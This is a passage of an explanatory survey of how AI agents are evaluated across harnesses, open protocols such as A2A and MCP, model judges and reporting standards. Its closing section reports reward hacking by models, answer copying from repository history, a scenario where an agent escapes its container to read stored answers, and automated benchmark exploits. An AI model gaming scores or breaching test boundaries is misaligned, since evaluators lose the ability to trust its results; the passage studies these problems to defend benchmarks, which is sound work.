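Zheng and colleagues then used the full approach to compare seven harnesses. To add a harness, a developer writes five short functions, which create the agent, send it the task, save its records, delete it and supply its container settings. Shared code does everything else, including collecting the patch when an agent crashes or runs out of time. Every harness got the same prompt and an hour per task, with a limit of 300 turns where the harness supported one. Each kept its own standing instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules, since those are part of what the comparison measures.

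With GLM 5.1, the seven harnesses scored between 62.9% and 73.1%, and OpenClaw came second. With the minimal adapter, it would have come last by more than 40 points, and a reader who saw only the ranking would have blamed OpenClaw's design. The largest gap between harnesses with any of the three models was 24.3 points, less than half the gap between OpenClaw's two adapters.

A sandbox can also disable part of an agent. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, so two of its search tools failed when Liu and Han blocked internet access to stop agents from finding the published fixes. They installed the program in advance for their main comparison. In Harbor, Shi and colleagues used a model judge to classify failed runs on hard tasks. The judge attributed 9.3% of GPT-5.4's runs in Terminus-2 to an obstacle in the environment, such as a missing tool or a blocked network,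 compared with 3.5% in Codex. It agreed only moderately with human reviewers on this category, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Does Harbor force agents into a command line?

Harbor starts Claude Code and Codex from a command line, but both agents then use their own loops, instructions and tools. Shi and colleagues ran ordinary releases of both, Claude Code 2.1.81 and Codex 0.115.0. Terminus-2, by contrast, acts only by typing commands. ICLR Blogposts objected that Harbor's command line keeps MCP-based agents such as Claude Code from running as intended, but this confuses how Harbor starts an agent with how the agent then works.

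If Harbor handicapped Claude Code, the agent should score lower there than on the original benchmarks. Two of the larger parity experiments allow this comparison. With Haiku 4.5, Claude Code scored 83.6% on the original version of ACE-Bench, a test of tool use with 973 tasks, and 83.2% in Harbor. On the 400 tasks of SpreadsheetBench, it scored 68.8% on the original version and 68.3% in Harbor. These results are evidence against such a handicap for Claude Code, at least on work of this kind.

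Other developers' agents can run in Harbor too. Liu and Han used it for their three main harnesses and for DeepSeek's command-line harness. DeepSeek's harness solved 21 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as many as Claude Code did in its first run with the same model.

Harbor can also offer an agent tools through MCP, as the GAIA2 adapter does, so the claim that MCP and Harbor are incompatible is false. However, GAIA2 is a poor example of the two working well together because of the fault in its adapter.

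The objection is stronger for agents that are not command-line programs. A research assistant that exists only as a website cannot be installed in a container, and an agent that works by looking at a screen needs a desktop. Harbor's contributors have written an adapter for the desktop benchmark OSWorld, but Shi and colleagues left it out of their evaluation to save time and computing power. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well Harbor would work for agents that click and type on a screen.

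## Connecting agents through open protocols

HAL and Harbor start the agent themselves, so its developer has to hand over a function or a program. Some agents exist only as a running service, such as a support assistant on a company's servers. A benchmark can test such an agent by sending it tasks over a network and scoring its responses. The developer must support an agreed message format, called a protocol, but can keep the agent's inner workings private.

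### The smallest version: two web addresses

The Remote Agent Integration Protocol comes from *A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a paper at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It requires an agent to respond at only two web addresses: /info, which describes the data formats the agent uses, and /invoke, which runs a task.

A separate layer called TaskConfig fits the benchmark's data to those formats. For example, if a course-advising agent takes its input in a field named "query" and returns a list of courses, TaskConfig would put the benchmark's question in that field and use a short search expression to extract the course code from the response.

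The platform's developers tried this on 30 examples of course advising, which involved searching for courses, looking up details and making recommendations. They compared an agent that calls functions with one that follows a graph of steps, without changing the data or the scoring. The trial shows that the same test can be used on two different designs, but it is too small to rank them. Two agents that each succeed about half the time could differ by 20 percentage points on 30 examples by chance.

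The protocol works best for tasks with one input and one output. The benchmark cannot give the agent access to a database or tools through the protocol's two addresses alone.

### A2A for tasks and MCP for tools

*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller arrangement called Agentified Agent Assessment. The benchmark becomes a judge agent that hands out tasks, collects the results and scores them. It exchanges tasks and results with the tested agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for giving work to another agent, while MCP provides access to tools. AgentBeats is also the name of the platform that runs these assessments.

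Open protocols are partly meant to make testing more realistic. The AgentBeats documentation argues that adapting an agent to each benchmark makes it differ from the version its customers use, so the score may not reflect how that version behaves.

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025). An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, network address and login requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that the receiving agent can reply at once or open a task that both agents track, and it can pause the task to ask for more information. It returns finished work as artifacts, such as files.

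MCP connects an agent to tools rather than to another agent. The agent's software and the tool server first exchange messages to establish how they will communicate and what the server offers. The agent's software can then call a function on the server.

### One assessment, message by message

A benchmark for scientific programming shows how the two protocols work together. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, test whether agents can use PETSc, a large library for numerical computing, as an expert would. The benchmark has six problems and came third in the coding track of a competition on AgentBeats. An assessment runs as follows:

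1. The platform starts both agents and sends the judge agent a request that contains the tested agent's network address and the settings for the assessment.
2. The judge agent opens an A2A task for the assessment and posts progress updates to it.
3. The judge agent sends the tested agent a message that describes one problem in ordinary language, including the equations to solve and the conditions at the boundaries.
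4. The tested agent writes a program in whatever way it likes. It returns the source files as artifacts, along with the name of the main file, the files' dependencies and the arguments for running them.
5. The judge agent calls two MCP tools, one that compiles the program and one that runs it, on a server with PETSc installed.
6. The judge agent applies 14 checks and returns the scores as another artifact, which the platform can add to a leaderboard.

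Only the judge agent uses MCP here, since the tested agent just submits code. The AgentBeats tutorial describes three other patterns. The judge agent can provide an environment, such as through MCP or a website, and observe what the tested agent does in it. It can also converse with the tested agent or run a game between several agents. A judge agent that provides the environment can record every action in it, while one that receives only files cannot tell how the tested agent produced them.

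### Where the agents run

Liu and colleagues identify five practical modes for running assessments when openness, privacy and reproducibility are limited. These three goals conflict because the more a tester controls, the more a developer has to disclose or give up. Public accounts of AgentBeats assessments describe three arrangements that show this conflict clearly.

Developers can keep their agents on their own machines and connect over the internet. For AgentBeats' public leaderboards, they instead package each agent as a Docker image, which GitHub's servers run in a clean environment. A settings file records which agents took part and with what options, so others can repeat the assessment. The benchmark's author must approve each result before it counts.

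The cloud company Lambda ran a stricter competition in March 2026, in which some agents tried to manipulate a model and others defended against them. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* describes the rules. The agents ran on Lambda's machines without open internet access, and all used the same small model. Each could call the model at most four times per response, and Lambda erased a defender's memory after every request.

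| Where the agent runs | What the developer discloses | What the tester can repeat | Which agents it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's machines | Only messages | Little, since the agent may have changed | Those without A2A support |
| GitHub's servers, from a published image | The agent's software, if the image is public | The same software and settings, though an outside model may have changed | Those that do not fit in a container |
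| The organizer's closed network | The agent's software, to the organizer | Nearly everything, including the model | Those that need their own model or online services |

Whatever the arrangement, an agent can still rank high on the leaderboard by luck. The sample leaderboard query in the AgentBeats documentation keeps only each agent's best run, and the sample assessment has three tasks. An agent that solves each task half the time would get all three right in one run out of eight, so with five submitted runs it would have about a 49% chance of at least one perfect score. A benchmark author can avoid this by averaging the runs or requiring more tasks.

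### What the competition and the coding study show

Liu and colleagues tested the approach in a five-month open competition that drew 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be tested. This turnout is good evidence that people can package many kinds of benchmark this way, but weaker evidence that existing agents connect easily, because participants built agents for the competition and the organizer, Berkeley RDI, offered over $1 million in prizes and resources.

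The numbers also do not show how many benchmarks each agent could handle. The last round addressed this by requiring each team to run one agent against at least five judge agents in at least three categories, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). The choices included benchmarks written for different kinds of agent, such as τ²-Bench, OSWorld-Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The organizers also asked that the agent adapt without hardcoding for particular benchmarks. They needed that rule because an agent can support A2A and still contain a separate program for each test.

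In a second study, Liu and colleagues ran coding agents through AgentBeats to check whether this way of testing changes the results. The scores agreed with the public record, and the study also produced direct comparisons between agents that nobody had published before. But coding is a favorable case because the result is usually a set of files that an agent can send as an artifact. The agreement does not show that desktop or customer-service tests would transfer as well.

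### A small case with logic problems

*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) used AgentBeats to compare two agents on 203 logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the agent has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

Both agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reasoned step by step in words. The other translated the problem into a program for a logic solver and had up to three attempts to repair a program that failed. The solver checks whether a set of statements can all be true at once. The conclusion is true if the premises contradict its negation, false if they contradict the conclusion itself, and uncertain otherwise.

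| Correct answer | Problems | Reasoning in words | Using a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73 | 65 | 66 |
| False | 61 | 27 | 47 |
| Uncertain | 69 | 58 | 63 |
| All | 203 | 150 (73.89%) | 176 (86.70%) |

The agents use the same model, so the 12.8-point gap comes from their design. The gap is about three standard errors, too large for the choice of problems to explain. Most of it comes from problems whose conclusion is false, where the solver agent got 20 more right.

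Mistakes in the data are unlikely to explain the gap either. Ni and colleagues checked the problems with an automatic theorem prover, which confirmed 154 directly and 10 more after repairs to their formal translations. They flagged the other 39 for manual review, but estimated that only about three of the 203 problems (1.5%) had a wrong recorded answer.

The judge agent in this study used fixed rules to read the final answer. It recorded timeouts, program errors and unreadable answers separately, so a tester can distinguish an agent that reasons badly from one that fails to deliver an answer. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary evaluation harness can do this too. They think the protocol's main advantage is that developers have to connect an agent only once. They did not test that advantage, since they built both agents and the judge agent themselves.

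### Would one protocol lock in a design?

The advice in ICLR Blogposts against settling on one protocol too early also applies to A2A. If the important benchmarks accept only A2A, developers have a reason to build agents that fit A2A, even where another design would work better. Nobody could tell from those benchmarks whether A2A itself lowers scores, because there would be no results from agents connected another way.

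Supporters of standards reply that waiting also has drawbacks. In a post promoting the CUBE interface, the AI Alliance counts 307 agent benchmarks and argues that the field can still adopt a shared standard. It says conversion would be enormously expensive once there are 700 benchmarks and years of incompatible software. It cites HTTP, the web's protocol, as a standard that arrived early enough.

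This is an argument for adopting some standard soon, and A2A already has rivals. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agent Protocol, which is maintained by AGI, Inc. and lets outside software start an agent, advance it step by step and inspect its progress. NVIDIA's *Drive a Remote Agent* tests agents that run as web services, provided they use the format of OpenAI's Responses interface. An agent that supports one of these formats still needs an adapter for the others, so competing standards would bring back some of the work that a single standard is supposed to save.

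CUBE may be easier than these two to combine with A2A. It standardizes how an agent observes and acts in a benchmark's environment, and Alexandre Lacoste and colleagues designed it to work within Python and over a network. A judge agent could therefore use a CUBE environment internally and still send its tasks over A2A. Lacoste co-wrote both proposals.

Benchmark designers can also limit the damage from choosing the wrong protocol by keeping the tasks, environment and verifier separate from the code that handles messages. Replacing A2A then means rewriting only that code. A2A can also be extended. Version 1.0.1, from May 2026, lets developers add new kinds of data, functions and task states, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), but an agent has to support each addition that a benchmark requires.

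### Supporting a protocol in name and in practice

Agents may support only part of a protocol. MCP servers can offer tools, resources (documents and data to read) and prompts (ready-made templates). ICLR Blogposts compared five agents and frameworks: Claude Code, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Smolagents, Llama Stack and Codex. All five supported tools, but only Claude Code supported resources and only the Agents SDK supported prompts.

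Suppose an airline customer-service benchmark provides the airline's policy as an MCP resource. Of the five agents, only Claude Code could read the policy through its standard connection, and the others would serve customers without knowing it. Their low scores would seem to result from poor judgment. The benchmark's author can prevent this by putting the policy in the task message or adding a tool that returns it.

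A2A standardizes how agents exchange artifacts, but not what those artifacts must contain for a given benchmark. The PETSc benchmark requires C source files and details of how to run them, while the step-by-step agent in the logic study had to put exactly one of three labels on its last line. According to the AgentBeats documentation, an agent with A2A support needs no adaptation to a particular benchmark. This is plausible for a general agent that can follow written instructions about the format, but less so for a specialized agent that always returns its work in one form.

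AgentBeats accepts agents written in any programming language, but it also imposes a design requirement, because each agent must run as an A2A server. A developer whose agent is a command-line program has to write a wrapper that receives messages and passes them to the agent. If the wrapper starts a new session for every message, the agent will not have access to what the customer said earlier. The poor connection would then lower the agent's score, as the minimal adapter lowered OpenClaw's.

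*SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor web pages over long periods, has fewer requirements. The tester supplies a shell command with blanks for the task and the starting page. The benchmark can test any agent that can use the web, provided a command can start it and the process ends when the agent finishes. This is easier for command-line agents, but an assistant available only as an online service would still need a wrapper, even though it might already support A2A. A benchmark that offered both connection methods would exclude fewer agents, since each method favors some agents over others.

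### What a tester cannot see

A remote agent's developer can replace its model, change its instructions or have a person answer the hard questions, and the judge agent would still receive the same kind of message. The agent card offers little protection because the developer writes it and signing it is optional, which attackers can also exploit. Even a valid signature would show only who issued the card, and the software behind the address could still change.

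AgentBeats requires every agent to start each assessment without memories or files from earlier ones. With a remote agent, the tester has to trust the developer to follow this rule. Running a published image in a clean environment enforces much of it, but an agent that can connect to an outside model may be able to get other outside help. Lambda's closed network blocks the easy ways to get such help, but it excludes agents that depend on online services. Lambda says its containers would not have stopped a determined attacker.

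Cost is hard to check for the same reason. Developers on AgentBeats use their own accounts with model providers, so a judge agent that only exchanges messages cannot measure how much a remote agent spent. It can measure time, but the measurement includes network delays, and according to the tutorial, the agents in one assessment may be on different continents. To enforce a budget, the tester needs to intercept the agent's calls to its model, as Lambda did with a program that counted each agent's calls.

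Even an honest agent's answer can be hard to assess from outside. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a data assistant that reports over A2A that tasks succeeded 41,203 times in a week. The message does not show which tables the assistant used, how recent they were or what counted as success. The post introduces an A2A extension that sends the database query and its sources along with the answer. A judge agent can then rerun the query if it has access to the data; otherwise, it has only the assistant's own account of its work.

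### When the judge is a language model

A benchmark can be packaged as a judge agent without using a language model for scoring. The judge agent in the logic study applied fixed rules, and 8 of the 14 checks in the PETSc benchmark use no language model. The other six do, and with the default weights they determine 30 of the 100 points, plus up to about 5 more for following the library's conventions. The language model also outputs a confidence level with each score, and higher-confidence scores count for more within their category. Zhang, Smith and colleagues advise against treating these scores as ground truth because they have not yet compared them with independent experts' opinions.

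In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of reusing neuroscience data, judge agents caught most of the faults that human experts found but also flagged many decisions the experts had accepted. The two versions of the judge agreed more with each other than with the experts. Adding a similar judge might therefore make the verdicts look more reliable without making them more accurate.

A judge can also be consistently too lenient. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in papers written by AI agents, had a second judge re-score 30 papers. The second judge was more lenient than the official one toward every agent but ranked the agents in a similar order. The difference was largest for Anthropic's agents, which could mean that the second judge favored its own vendor's agents, but it was not statistically significant. A consistently lenient judge is less of a problem for a leaderboard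 than a change of judge, because a new judge could raise later agents' scores even if their work were no better.

A judge that only examines finished work costs little to run. *K-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real requests from scientists, and its three judge models used their own tools to inspect the files from each run. They produced 4,806 assessments for $996.99. Each assessment cost about 21 cents and took about two minutes. All but eight were in the required format on the first attempt, though that doesn't show the scores were correct.

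## Choosing what to hold fixed and what to report

Once several agents can connect to a benchmark, the tester has to decide which parts of them to keep the same. The right choice depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Three designs for a comparison

| Design | Question it answers | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common harness for every model | Which model does better in this harness? | One set of runs per model, and one harness to maintain | The harness may suit some models better than others |
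| Each model in its native harness | Which finished agent does better? | One set of runs per model, but several products to install and keep track of | Readers may credit the model with the harness's work |
| A grid that crosses models with harnesses | How much of a difference comes from the model, the harness or the fit between them? | One set of runs for every combination | The answer depends on which models and harnesses the tester picked |

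Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept model comparisons that use either a common harness or a grid of models and harnesses. The smallest grid they consider valid has two of each. The task order, environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules must stay the same throughout. The harnesses must also differ in a way likely to affect the work, such as how they shorten the history.

Their own grid of three models and three harnesses cost $215.79 in model fees. Testing the three models in one harness would have cost between $66.50 and $78.27. A grid is therefore affordable for short coding tasks, but much less so for benchmarks like ERP-Bench, where one browser agent cost $77 per task.

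### The case for one fixed harness

For Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues ran all 14 models in a harness they wrote themselves. They decided against product harnesses such as Claude Code because these handle tools and retries differently and change between releases. They argue that nobody can reproduce a score once the product it came from has been updated.

Products change quickly. According to *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026), OpenAI's Codex had 518 releases in 293 days. In an experiment described in the same article, researchers kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of another coding harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend.

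Chance could explain much of that range. If 13% of tasks changed outcome in a rerun, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, and each release ran twice, the scores of 35 equally good releases would still span about 11 points. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence that any two releases truly differ by 16 points than it does that newer releases are not reliably better than older ones.

A tester can also handle updates by recording the release number and keeping a copy of the software, as long as the old release still works with the model provider's service. The other part of the argument, that a product's score reflects its engineering as well as the model, applies to any harness, including Claw-Eval's. The advantage of Claw-Eval's harness is that every model gets the same engineering and anyone can read the code.

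### Does a common harness treat models equally?

The same code may suit some models better than others. Ye and colleagues modeled their harness partly on Claude Code, so they checked whether it favored Claude models. The harness rejected 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls as wrongly formatted, compared with 1.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and models from other companies led on some measures.

These checks make a strong bias toward Claude less likely, but they don't show that the harness is neutral. The rejection rate across all 14 models was 3.3%, while the six models with published rates were all at 2.1% or below. If every model made about the same number of calls, the other eight averaged about 4.7%. Some of those models may be worse at calling tools, and only a second harness could show whether the format caused the higher rate.

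The other common objection is that a test with a common harness measures an agent nobody deploys. The difference between the tested and deployed agents may matter mostly for cost. Liu and Han's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. A ranking from a common harness could therefore identify the right model but be a poor guide to what it will cost to use.

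### Small standard harnesses as a test case

A small harness may make comparisons fairer because it has few features that could favor one model. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent with the same prompts, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The research organization Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, but warns that any standard harness contains design choices that affect models differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

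Liu and Han's results are more favorable to mini-SWE-agent, whose average score over four models was within 0.2 points of Claude Code's. METR found something similar with its own simple harnesses. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared each product with one of METR's two usual harnesses: ReAct, a simple loop, or Triframe, which has the model propose several possible actions and rate them before it takes one.

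The researcher resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain Claude Code's result, because raising its token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate.

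One likely reason is that people normally supervise these products while they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to answer. A native harness tested without a user therefore also differs somewhat from the agent that people deploy.

METR's result supports using simple harnesses, but not necessarily the same one for every model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and METR compared those pairings with the products. If it had used ReAct for both models, GPT-5 might have looked weaker.

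### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

HAL was built around common harnesses, and its experience with CORE-Bench shows how badly this approach can understate a model's ability. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. HAL usually ran this test with CORE-Agent, a harness that could run models from different developers.

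In late 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, below the older Claude Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness based on Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results, and Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) describes what they found.

Anthropic's summary of the episode combined the effects of changing the harness and correcting the grading, but Kapoor reported them separately. With the original automatic grading, Opus 4.5 solved 19 of 45 tasks in CORE-Agent (42.2%) and 35 in Claude Code (77.8%). Changing the harness alone therefore added 35.6 percentage points. It also cut the cost of the run from $168.99 to $87.16, not counting discounts for stored input, according to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

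The team then reviewed the grading by hand. When they built the benchmark, they had run each paper's code three times and used the variation between runs to set the range of acceptable answers. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a rounding difference made a correct answer fail.

The team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks affected by rounding or unclear wording and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. This brought the score to 42 of 44, or 95.5%, and HAL declared the benchmark solved. (Ten failures minus eight corrections and one removal would leave one failure instead of two. Either the removed task or one of the eight must already have counted as a success.)

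The leaderboard shows a corrected score, 95.5%, only for this agent. Other agents may have lost points on the same tasks, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 42.2% and 77.8%.

Carlini also submitted runs with three older Claude models, which together with HAL's own runs make a small grid:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
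| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |

Opus 4.1 solved four more tasks than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but 16 fewer in Claude Code. Each combination had only one run, so a four-task difference could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 tasks out of 45.

Claude Code was not better for every model, and Kapoor is unsure why the gains varied so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Testing Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would help distinguish the two explanations, but Kapoor reports no such test.

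The HAL team had assumed that one harness could serve many models reasonably well. After this result, the team considered looking for harnesses that suit particular models. It has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard so that it can work on measuring reliability, according to Princeton University's *HAL*.

### Measuring a model at its best

In a safety assessment, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose a company had planned to add safeguards once a model could reproduce half of the papers in CORE-Bench. Tests with CORE-Agent would have put Opus 4.5 below that threshold, although the model already scored well above it in a harness its developer offered to the public.

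Outside assessors may also depend on the developer to tell them whether a model can do better. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concluded that further development along current trends would pose a low risk from the threats it studied. METR based that conclusion partly on time horizons and partly on what OpenAI said about the model's expected abilities and about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

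METR's results show that testing a model in its native harness, an obvious first step, may not raise its score. Ideally, a tester would build a special harness for each model and task, but OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* describes this as impractical for now. For comparisons, OpenAI recommends either a shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. Choosing in advance keeps a tester from trying many harnesses and publishing only the most flattering result.

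OpenAI suggests its own Codex as one possible shared harness. Codex is open source, which helps others repeat a test, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than other companies' models are. Testing with Claude Code and a small harness as well would reduce the risk of favoring OpenAI's models.

Adjusting a harness until the score rises may also produce changes that help only on the tasks used for tuning. To avoid this, *Best Practice* (2026) recommends trying ideas on 2 to 5 tasks, tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and using the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It formally excludes agent evaluations but says that many of its practices apply to them.

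This split is difficult for small agent benchmarks. CORE-Bench has 45 tasks, so the split would leave only 9 to 14 for the final score, and each task would be worth 7 to 11 percentage points. A better option is HAL's private set of different papers, which the HAL team had planned to use once an agent passed 80%. A high score on those papers would show that the Claude Code result did not depend on tuning to the original ones.

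Even a careful search can miss a better harness, so an assessor should report which harnesses and settings the search covered and how much it cost. The assessor should also report whether the model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

### What official guidance asks for

Lawmakers have largely left these choices to the people who run the tests. El Filali and Bedar note that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires standardized protocols for evaluating some general-purpose models but does not define them. The accompanying code of practice calls for results that are reproducible and that carry over to real conditions. These aims can conflict, since a frozen research harness is easier to reproduce than a current product but further from real use.

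In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published draft guidance called NIST AI 800-2. The guidance is voluntary and covers both language models and agents, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its main recommendations, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), are that evaluators document test settings, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the results support. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want it to be required for judging safety.

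The International Network recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also recommends recording which company serves the model, because two providers can offer the same model with different context limits or compression.

### The Harness Card

The most detailed proposal for agents is the Harness Card of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, which describes a harness in seven parts. The last column shows their entries for the full version of the harness in their experiment.

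| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits on time and steps | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Available tools, their descriptions, how errors appear | Tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, shortening of the history, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; search returns five earlier steps |
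| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | Up to three attempts after an error; can go back up to three saved states |
| Observability | Logs, and whether others can examine failures | Full logs; ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work before it finishes | Self-checks, output checks and detection of loops |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

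The card helps a reader see where two harnesses differ, but its required fields leave out the harness's release number and standing instructions. Two releases of Codex could have identical cards and still behave differently. The card also doesn't cover the model's settings, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues report separately.

The card is hard to fill in completely. The published specification for the full harness does not state whether the agents could use the internet, although network access is a required field. Jain's tests on SWE-bench Pro suggest that this can matter a great deal, since one model's score fell by more than 20 points when it lost access to the web and the repository's history.

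Disclosure cannot stop a company from testing ten harnesses and reporting the best, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If the company stated how it chose the harness and which ones it rejected, readers could at least see that it had done this.

### A good report line

Few leaderboard readers will open a seven-part card, so the most important facts belong next to the score. Each row of Snorkel AI's code quality leaderboard lists the model, harness, release number, reasoning effort and cost. GPT-6 Astra has a strict score of 16.3% there at the highest effort setting and 14.8% at medium. The rows also show that the highest-effort run used Codex 0.153.3 and the medium run used 0.159.2, so the extra effort may not be the reason for the difference.

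The following line applies the same idea to one result from Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment. It includes the purpose of the test and marks the missing information.

> GPT-5.4 in the "Full" research harness scored 63.5% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its two runs scored 64% and 63%, and the choice of tasks gives a standard error of just under 5 points. OpenAI served the model with default settings and at most 4,096 output tokens per call. The agent was limited to 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each, and its work was scored with SWE-bench's own tests. The total model cost was $23.05 for 10.0 million tokens. Whether the agent had internet access is not stated. The harness was a research version, and its full specification is published. The experiment was designed to compare three models across three harnesses, not to estimate GPT-5.4's best performance.

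## Protecting the benchmark from the agents it tests

A benchmark score is meaningless if the agent copied the answers or altered its own result, even if the tester reports every setting of the run. Opening a benchmark to any agent increases this risk. The author of a test with one reference agent knows which tools that agent has, but an open test often has to provide a whole working computer because some agents click, some type commands and some write programs. The tester has usually not read the submitted agents' code, and reading it would not be enough because the model writes new commands during the run. The tester therefore has to treat every agent as untrusted code, meaning a program that might do anything its permissions allow.

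An agent can cheat even if its developer is honest. Models sometimes raise the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) cites METR's finding that two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this unprompted in more than 30% of runs. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

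Such shortcuts can raise a score considerably. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the repository's history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

### The boundaries of a test

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) use a fictional benchmark, BrokenBench, to explain the problem in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*. It gives an agent C programs, each with a known vulnerability, in isolated containers. The agent can read the source code, compile and run the programs, and use analysis tools. For each program, it has to name the type of vulnerability, find the affected function and write a working demonstration. The correct answers are on the host, the computer that runs the containers.

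In one scenario, the agent examines the container instead of the programs. It discovers that the container can reach the software that manages containers on the host, uses this access to read the answers, and gets every program right without analyzing any of them. BrokenBench's designers had kept the answers outside the container but had given the container a permission the task did not require.

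A benchmark needs boundaries between the agent and several other things:

| What the agent reaches | What this spoils |
|---|---|
| The verifier, or files and programs the verifier relies on | The score, because the agent can set it without doing the work |
| The stored answers | The task, because the agent only has to copy |
| The outside network | The task, if the answers are online, and possibly other people's systems |
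| The host computer | Potentially all of the above |
| Other agents taking the test | The comparison, because one agent's score may include other agents' work |
| The record of its own run | The evidence that would reveal any of this |

The agent is allowed to change the environment because most tasks require it. But the verifier then has to examine what the agent left there, which may include code or text that affects the verifier itself, so the two can never be completely isolated from each other.

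An agent can also spoil a result by accident. In another BrokenBench scenario, the agent writes a program to test the target, but the program itself crashes because of a bug. The verifier checks only whether something crashed, so the agent gets credit for a vulnerability in its own code.

Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is a carefully checked cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an average Linux system, escaping from the container may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. They consider the problem worst in security tests, where cheating takes the same skill that the test measures. The problem also arises in other tests, because a shortcut saves more effort when the task is hard.

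### What the Berkeley audits found

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. Buntz reports that the team's agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

The next month, much the same team described BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in the main experiments) to study how a benchmark computes its scores, look for weaknesses and write an exploit. The exploit must use the benchmark's official starting point and may rely only on information and actions available to a model during the test. Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. It scored nearly perfectly on nine, including OSWorld, and below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench.

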